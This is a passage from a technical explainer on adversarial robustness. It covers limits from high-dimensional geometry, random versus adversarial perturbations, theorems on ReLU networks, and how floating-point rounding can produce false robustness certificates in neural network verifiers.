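Doubling the distance limit from 0.104 to 0.208 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

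The group compared this limit with 60 trained networks, four for each combination of three architectures and five training set sizes. The architectures were the two described above and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters. The measured distances were always close to the limit. The comparison excludes the most accurate networks, whose error rates were too low to measure. The network with no errors in 20 million samples seems to fall somewhat short of the limit. The attack found an average distance of 0.18, while even an error rate of 1 in 5 million would allow 0.23.

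### Does the limit carry over to images?

On this data set, the only way to move errors much farther away is to make fewer of them. This may not be true of images. For MNIST, Gilmer's group constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images but is 6.59 away from a random image on average. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The hypothetical set lies at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most, whereas a sphere varies equally in all directions. The set shows that MNIST's geometry does not force errors to be as close as the network's were.

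The sphere theorem also assumes that the samples cover the whole sphere evenly. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) considers classes each concentrated on a small part of a sphere in 100 dimensions, and finds that a classifier that cuts the sphere in half between them is quite robust. Zhao describes the theorem as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

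Even on the concentric spheres, the theorem limits only classifiers that make errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between samples makes almost no errors, with or without an attack, given a modest amount of training data. In high dimensions, two random points are nearly always about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere and about 1.64 apart if one is on the outer sphere. A small change to a point barely affects these distances, so they reliably show which sphere it belongs to.

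### When a larger robust sphere is not better

A larger robustness radius is better only if the true label is the same throughout the ball. A radius of 0.35 at a point on the inner sphere would be a defect, because the ball would contain the point's counterpart on the outer sphere, which the classifier would mislabel. A radius of 0.25 causes no error by itself, but it limits the counterpart's radius to at most 0.05.

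A classifier can be too sensitive to some changes and too insensitive to others. Suppose it uses only 250 of the 500 coordinates. Their combined length is about 0.71 at a typical inner point and about 0.92 at a typical outer point. If the classifier switches labels at 0.81, it is right on more than 99.9% of random points. Its robustness radius at a typical inner point is only about 0.11, less than the perfect classifier's 0.15. But a change of length 0.38 to the other 250 coordinates can move that point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) studies both sorts of failure using a classifier that ignores some of the coordinates.

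For images, researchers have to choose a distance within which they assume the true label is constant. Fawzi and colleagues discuss an MNIST example in which an L2 ball of radius 3.96 contains both a natural 3 and a natural 7, so a classifier should not give the whole ball one label. In their own experiments, they set this distance to a tenth of the average distance between a training image and the nearest image of the other class. They acknowledge that all such choices are stand-ins for human perception.

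*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) sets a separate radius for each sample, equal to a fixed fraction of the distance to the nearest sample with a different label. If the fraction is at most one half, the balls around samples of different classes never overlap. In high dimensions, however, the nearest sample of the other class can be much farther away than the nearest point of that class. With 10,000 random samples on each of the concentric spheres, the closest pair from different classes would be about 1.4 apart. A fraction of one half would give radii of 0.7 or more, although the true label can change at a distance of 0.3.

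Requiring a robustness radius also constrains where the decision boundary can go. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. They prove that training for robustness at radius ε moves the boundary at most order ε away from the most accurate one if that most accurate boundary is regular enough, and at most order √ε otherwise.

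### Random changes against chosen ones

The factor proportional to √n between random and adversarial changes, mentioned earlier for linear classifiers, follows from a short calculation. We take a linear classifier with weights w and a sample whose L2 radius is r, then add a change of length η to the sample in a uniformly random direction u.

1. The label changes only if the noise moves the sample at least r towards the boundary. That means the component of u in the direction of the boundary must be at least r/η.
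2. This component behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere, so it is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n.
3. The probability that the label changes is therefore about Φ(−r√n/η).
4. For this probability to reach 1%, r√n/η must equal 2.33, so η ≈ 0.43·√n·r.

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with n = 3072, the noise must be about 24 times as long as the smallest adversarial change. Fawzi and colleagues prove bounds that do not rely on the normal approximation and put the factor between 17 and 38.

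Their measurements agree well with the estimate. A linear classifier that separates the digits 4 and 5 had an average radius of 0.08 against chosen changes and 0.97 against random ones, a ratio of 12. The formula also gives 12 for n = 784. For airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, the radii were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of about 24. The close match is partly luck, because the smaller radii are rounded to two decimals. The ratio was also large for classifiers with curved boundaries. For example, a third-degree polynomial classifier had radii of 0.24 and 2.51 on the digits.

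Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested the same contrast on deep networks. They ran a gradient attack on each image. When the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the adversarial change. The table gives results for test images. The figures for the first three data sets are medians over networks that each separate two classes.

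| Data and network | Accuracy | Attack succeeds | Noise succeeds, up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

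The noise columns include only images on which the attack succeeded, and they count an image if at least one of 2,000 random changes altered its label. For the ImageNet networks, in nearly all cases none of the 2,000 changes altered the label, even when the changes were up to ten times as long as a known adversarial change.

The group also proves that if the boundary is flat and at distance ε, a random point in a ball of radius δ lies beyond it with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). For CIFAR-10 and δ = 10ε, that is about 1 in 10 million, so 2,000 attempts should almost never include a success. Yet at least one attempt succeeded on 40.6% of the images. One possible reason is that the boundaries are not flat. Another is that the attack overestimated ε. If the true distance were half as large, the bound would rise to about 1%, and 2,000 attempts could easily include a success.

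Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images. Training this way lowered accuracy considerably but hardly reduced the attack's success. Their result is about the trained network, not a smoothed classifier built from it.

### Theorems on ReLU networks that seem to disagree

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that networks with random weights have adversarial examples very close to their inputs. *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (Kůrková, 2026) concludes that deep ReLU networks become more robust as the number of inputs grows. The table lists the assumptions and conclusion of each theorem, where n is the number of inputs, N is the number of units, and r is the length of the change. The distance from the input to the nearest edge of its region is a,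 counting any piece of the decision boundary as an edge.

| | Bartlett and colleagues | Kůrková |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Chosen, along the gradient | Random direction |
| Weights | Random, normally distributed | Any |
| Architecture | Fully connected, fixed depth, no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | Fully connected, any depth and width |
| Inputs | Any one input except zero, for most draws of the weights | All inputs that are not on an edge |
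| Result | A change of order 1/√n, relative to the input's length, flips the label | The label survives with probability at least 1 − N·exp(−a²n/(2r²)) |

The proof by Bartlett's group shows that a random network is almost linear in a fairly large ball around the input. For a linear function with random weights, the boundary is typically about 1/√n times the input's length away from the input, for the same reason that a random point on a sphere lies near the equator. The first-order estimate, which is unreliable for trained networks, therefore works well for random ones. The constant in the theorem grows exponentially with depth. The paper leaves open whether trained networks stay this close to linear.

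Bartlett's group also shows that the result reverses at extreme depth. Extremely deep and wide random networks give nearly the same score to all inputs of equal length, so almost none of these networks has adversarial examples among such inputs. This robustness is as useless as that of a constant classifier. The theorem requires at least n³ layers, which is 29 billion for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

Daniely (2025) reports in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* that Montanari and Wu later removed the theorem's condition on the widths, and he proves a similar result for convolutional networks of fixed depth. His proof resembles the one for the concentric spheres. If a random network gives each label to a substantial share of inputs, then by an isoperimetric inequality nearly every input is close to inputs of both labels.

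Kůrková's proof uses the fact that a linear region has at most N flat sides. A random change of length r crosses any given side with probability at most exp(−a²n/(2r²)), and adding up these probabilities gives the bound.

The theorems are consistent because one concerns the worst direction and the other a random direction. Both effects occur in a linear classifier with n = 10,000 and an input of length 1 at distance 0.01 from the boundary. A change of length 0.01 in the worst direction reaches the boundary, while a change of length 0.2 in a random direction crosses it with a probability below 4 in a million.

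Kůrková's bound also does not imply that the robustness radius grows with n, because the theorem takes the distance a as given. This distance is a certified L2 radius, the same one that Croce's group computes from the sample's own region. Increasing n improves the bound only if a does not shrink too fast relative to r. Kůrková notes that inputs very close to an edge do not benefit, and gives 1/n as the scale for "very close", although the formula implies 1/√n.

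In a random network, a does shrink. In one with 3,072 inputs, a single hidden layer of 1,000 units and no added constants, the nearest edge is typically about 0.002% of the input's length away. The theorem guarantees a 99% chance of keeping the label only for random changes of up to about 0.03% of that length, whereas the nearest adversarial example is typically at about 2%. Since a is roughly proportional to 1/√n in such a network, n cancels out of the exponent, so for noise of a fixed relative length the guarantee does not improve as the number of inputs grows, and it gets worse with every added unit.

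## The same network in floating-point arithmetic

The proof that every correctly classified sample has a robust sphere treats the network as a continuous function of real numbers. A computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which has finitely many numbers and rounds the result of almost every operation. A small enough ball around a sample contains no other representable input, so the radius is still positive, but only trivially. In a larger ball, rounding may make the computed margin zero or negative at some inputs even if the exact margin is positive throughout the ball.

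The common float32 format stores 24 significant binary digits, so rounding a result to float32 changes it by at most about 0.00000006 of its size. Float64 stores 53 digits, and float16 stores 11.

### How rounding can change a label

Suppose the wrong class has a score of 0 and the score of the correct class is the sum of 100,000,000, 3, −100,000,000 and −1. The exact margin is 2. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 3 to 100,000,000 or subtracting 1 from it leaves it unchanged. The computed margin therefore depends on the order in which the terms are added.

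| Order of the sum | Computed margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 3 − 1 | 2 | Correct label |
| 100,000,000 + 3 − 1 − 100,000,000 | 0 | Tie |
| 100,000,000 + 3 − 100,000,000 − 1 | −1 | Wrong label |

Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order in which they add the partial results can vary from run to run. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) shows that this variation alone can change the label of the same input, especially close to the decision boundary. According to the paper, standard tests may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6% because they ignore this variation. An attacker can influence the order by running other programs on the same processor.

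In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues study deterministic replacements for the operations whose results can vary between runs. The replacements make the results repeatable but don't remove the rounding errors.

### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant usually understates the radius, but Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this slack doesn't always absorb rounding errors. The paper tests a certifier by James Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

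Murray searched along the line from a test image to an adversarial example for two points with different computed labels. A pair counted only if the certifier approved the first point at a radius that included the second. Murray found such pairs for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, stopping after 30 for each. The L2 radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in float32, between 0.0004 and 0.009 in float16, and at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in float64.

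The float32 radii are far too small to matter for stored photographs. Valid 8-bit images form a grid in which any two different images are at least 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart in all three norms, so a ball of smaller radius around one image contains no others. Larger L∞ radii can be rounded down to a whole number of levels, since a radius of 2.5/255 covers the same images as 2/255. A tiny error in a certificate therefore usually makes no difference on the grid.

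Murray next used a gradient search to look for 8-bit adversarial examples for the certified test images at the radii normally used for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), and found none. This does not prove that none exist, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most of the images passed the certifier's check by a comfortable margin.

The result changes if an attacker controls the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the input of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes the scores very little and leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged. But float32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys any finer detail in the hidden units.

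Altering the network lowered its accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the certificate was false, because the search found an 8-bit adversarial example within the certified radius. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). A better search might find more false certificates.

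### A certificate that allows for rounding

Rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant does not solve the problem. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed a single pixel by up to a millionth and saw the scores fluctuate irregularly, although no ReLU unit switched on or off.

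Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds the difference between computed and exact values. Let D_l be a bound on the L2 length of this difference after layer l, valid for every input in the ball. The input itself has no rounding error, so D₀ = 0. Each layer then gives

D_l = α_l·D_{l−1} + β_l.

The factor α_l is slightly larger than the spectral norm of the layer's weights, because a layer can stretch an incoming error like any other change in its input. The term β_l accounts for the layer's own rounding. Apart from a contribution from the biases, it is roughly (n + 1)·u·‖|W|‖₂·s, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, u is the largest relative rounding error, |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value, and s is the greatest possible length of the layer's input. These error bounds hold for any order of summation, but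 they fail if a number exceeds the largest value of the format, so the method also checks each layer for overflow.

Carrying these bounds through the last layer gives a limit E(ε) on the rounding error in the gap between two scores at any input within distance ε of the sample. Let M̂ be the computed gap at the sample and K the Lipschitz constant of the exact gap. The proof has three steps.

1. The exact gap at the sample is at least M̂ − E(0).
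2. Within distance ε, the exact gap falls by at most Kε.
3. At any point in the ball, the computed gap is at most E(ε) smaller than the exact one.

The computed label therefore stays the same throughout the ball if, for every wrong class,

M̂ − Kε − E(0) − E(ε) > 0.

In exact arithmetic, the condition is just M − Kε > 0. In the two-neuron network, M = 3 and K ≈ 3.62, which gives a certified L2 radius of 0.829. At that radius the two error terms add up to about 0.000003 in float32, so the certified radius shrinks by less than a millionth. In float16 they add up to about 0.025, and the radius drops to 0.822.

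How much rounding matters in practice depends on the size of the margin relative to the error. If the margin is much larger, the certificate still holds with a small correction. If M̂ is no larger than 2E(0), the condition fails even at ε = 0, and the method guarantees no positive radius.

The new certifier rejected all the counterexamples from the earlier searches and certified no images for the altered networks at the usual radii. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate Python program that was not checked this way.

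### What the correction costs

The error bound is a worst case, and Murray describes a way to tighten it before a network is deployed. The certifier also runs each sample through the network in float64 and measures how far the float32 values differ from the float64 ones. It then replaces some of the worst-case limits with this measurement and the measured lengths of the hidden layers' outputs.

The table shows the share of test samples that the certifier proved robust and the network classified correctly. HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

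| Data set | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Float32, worst-case bound | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

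The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the share falls by more than half. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input, while Kε grows with the radius. On CIFAR-10, the length of the input plus ε is about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times on 62-class EMNIST. The network's size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point.

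As a result, the average allowance for rounding on CIFAR-10 is 1.09 times the average Kε. An image needs roughly twice the margin it would in exact arithmetic, so the correction roughly halves its certified radius. Much of this loss comes from the worst-case bound rather than actual rounding errors, since the measurements recover more than half of it.

Wider networks also lose more certified samples. On HIGGS, the share of samples certified, correctly classified or not, fell by 0.4 percentage points with 128 units per layer and by 5.9 points with 1,024. With measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points.

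Certifying a sample with the worst-case bound took 2 to 8 milliseconds on a laptop, and up to 16 milliseconds with measurements. Computing each network's spectral norms, which has to be done only once, took between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes. For the CIFAR-10 network it took 20 seconds, compared with tens of hours for the older method with exact fractions.

GPUPoly, a verifier that can also account for rounding, adds an allowance for it to every product in its analysis. This cut the share of samples it could prove robust on the 47-class EMNIST set from 54.5% to 0.7%, even though Murray deliberately undercounted its rounding errors. Rounding did not reduce the share either tool could certify in float64, but neither tool could certify any samples in float16.

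### False results from verifiers and smoothing

Complete verifiers are more vulnerable to rounding errors because their bounds have no slack. Jia and Rinard tested the mixed-integer verifier from Tjeng's group on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They darkened test images until the verifier only just declared them robust, then found the point with the smallest margin in the ball around each image. They randomly changed that point's pixels by less than a millionth until the computed label changed.

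This worked in 82 of 320 cases (64 images, each tested with five ways of computing the network's convolutions). The fastest of the five, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The images were deliberately borderline, so the success rate is little evidence of how often this would work on ordinary ones. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the borderline versions. Its bounds were loose enough to avoid false certificates here, but the two authors also built a network on which CROWN gave one.

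*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also constructs networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. Murray describes later work on networks with a hidden fault that depends on the computer's precision or order of summation, not on the input. A verifier that examines the network only in exact arithmetic cannot detect such a fault.

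Rounding in the certifier's calculation can also make a certified radius too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) tested the radius formula for linear classifiers (the margin divided by the norm of the weights) on random classifiers with up to 100 inputs. They found adversarial examples within the computed radius for about half of the classifiers at the higher dimensions. The share was about 5% when they counted only examples whose true distance was proven to be within the radius, so most of the violations depended on rounding in the measured distance.

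On an ordinary MNIST network, a mixed-integer verifier approved 1,531 of 9,671 radii at which Jin and colleagues already had an adversarial example. They measured the distances to these examples in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so some of the examples may actually lie outside the approved radius.

Jin's group proposes fixing this with interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the certifier's calculation with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The certifier then reports the lower limit for the radius. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Subtracting a small fixed amount from the radius instead would be unsafe, because the group could construct linear classifiers whose computed radius was too large by more than 0.1.

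Randomized smoothing has the same weakness, since its proof assumes noise of infinite precision. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give a case where the certified radius is 1.26 but an adversarial example lies at distance 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10. Their corrected method for inputs on a grid, such as 8-bit images, takes about as long as the original. It gave very similar certificates on the image classifiers they tested, so the error seems to have had little effect on those networks.

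### Verifying the network that actually runs

Another solution is to change the network so that its rounding errors can be removed. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the hidden values to multiples of one fixed step and the weights to multiples of another. Every exact sum is then a multiple of the product of the two steps. If this product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function, although coarse steps may reduce accuracy.

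Programmers can also verify the network's code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), by Edoardo Manino and colleagues, tests eight general program verifiers on 912 cases. In the basic setup, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC made no mistakes but settled only 162 cases, and PeSCo wrongly declared 10 unsafe cases safe. Murray notes that the largest network in this collection has 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest network in the table above.
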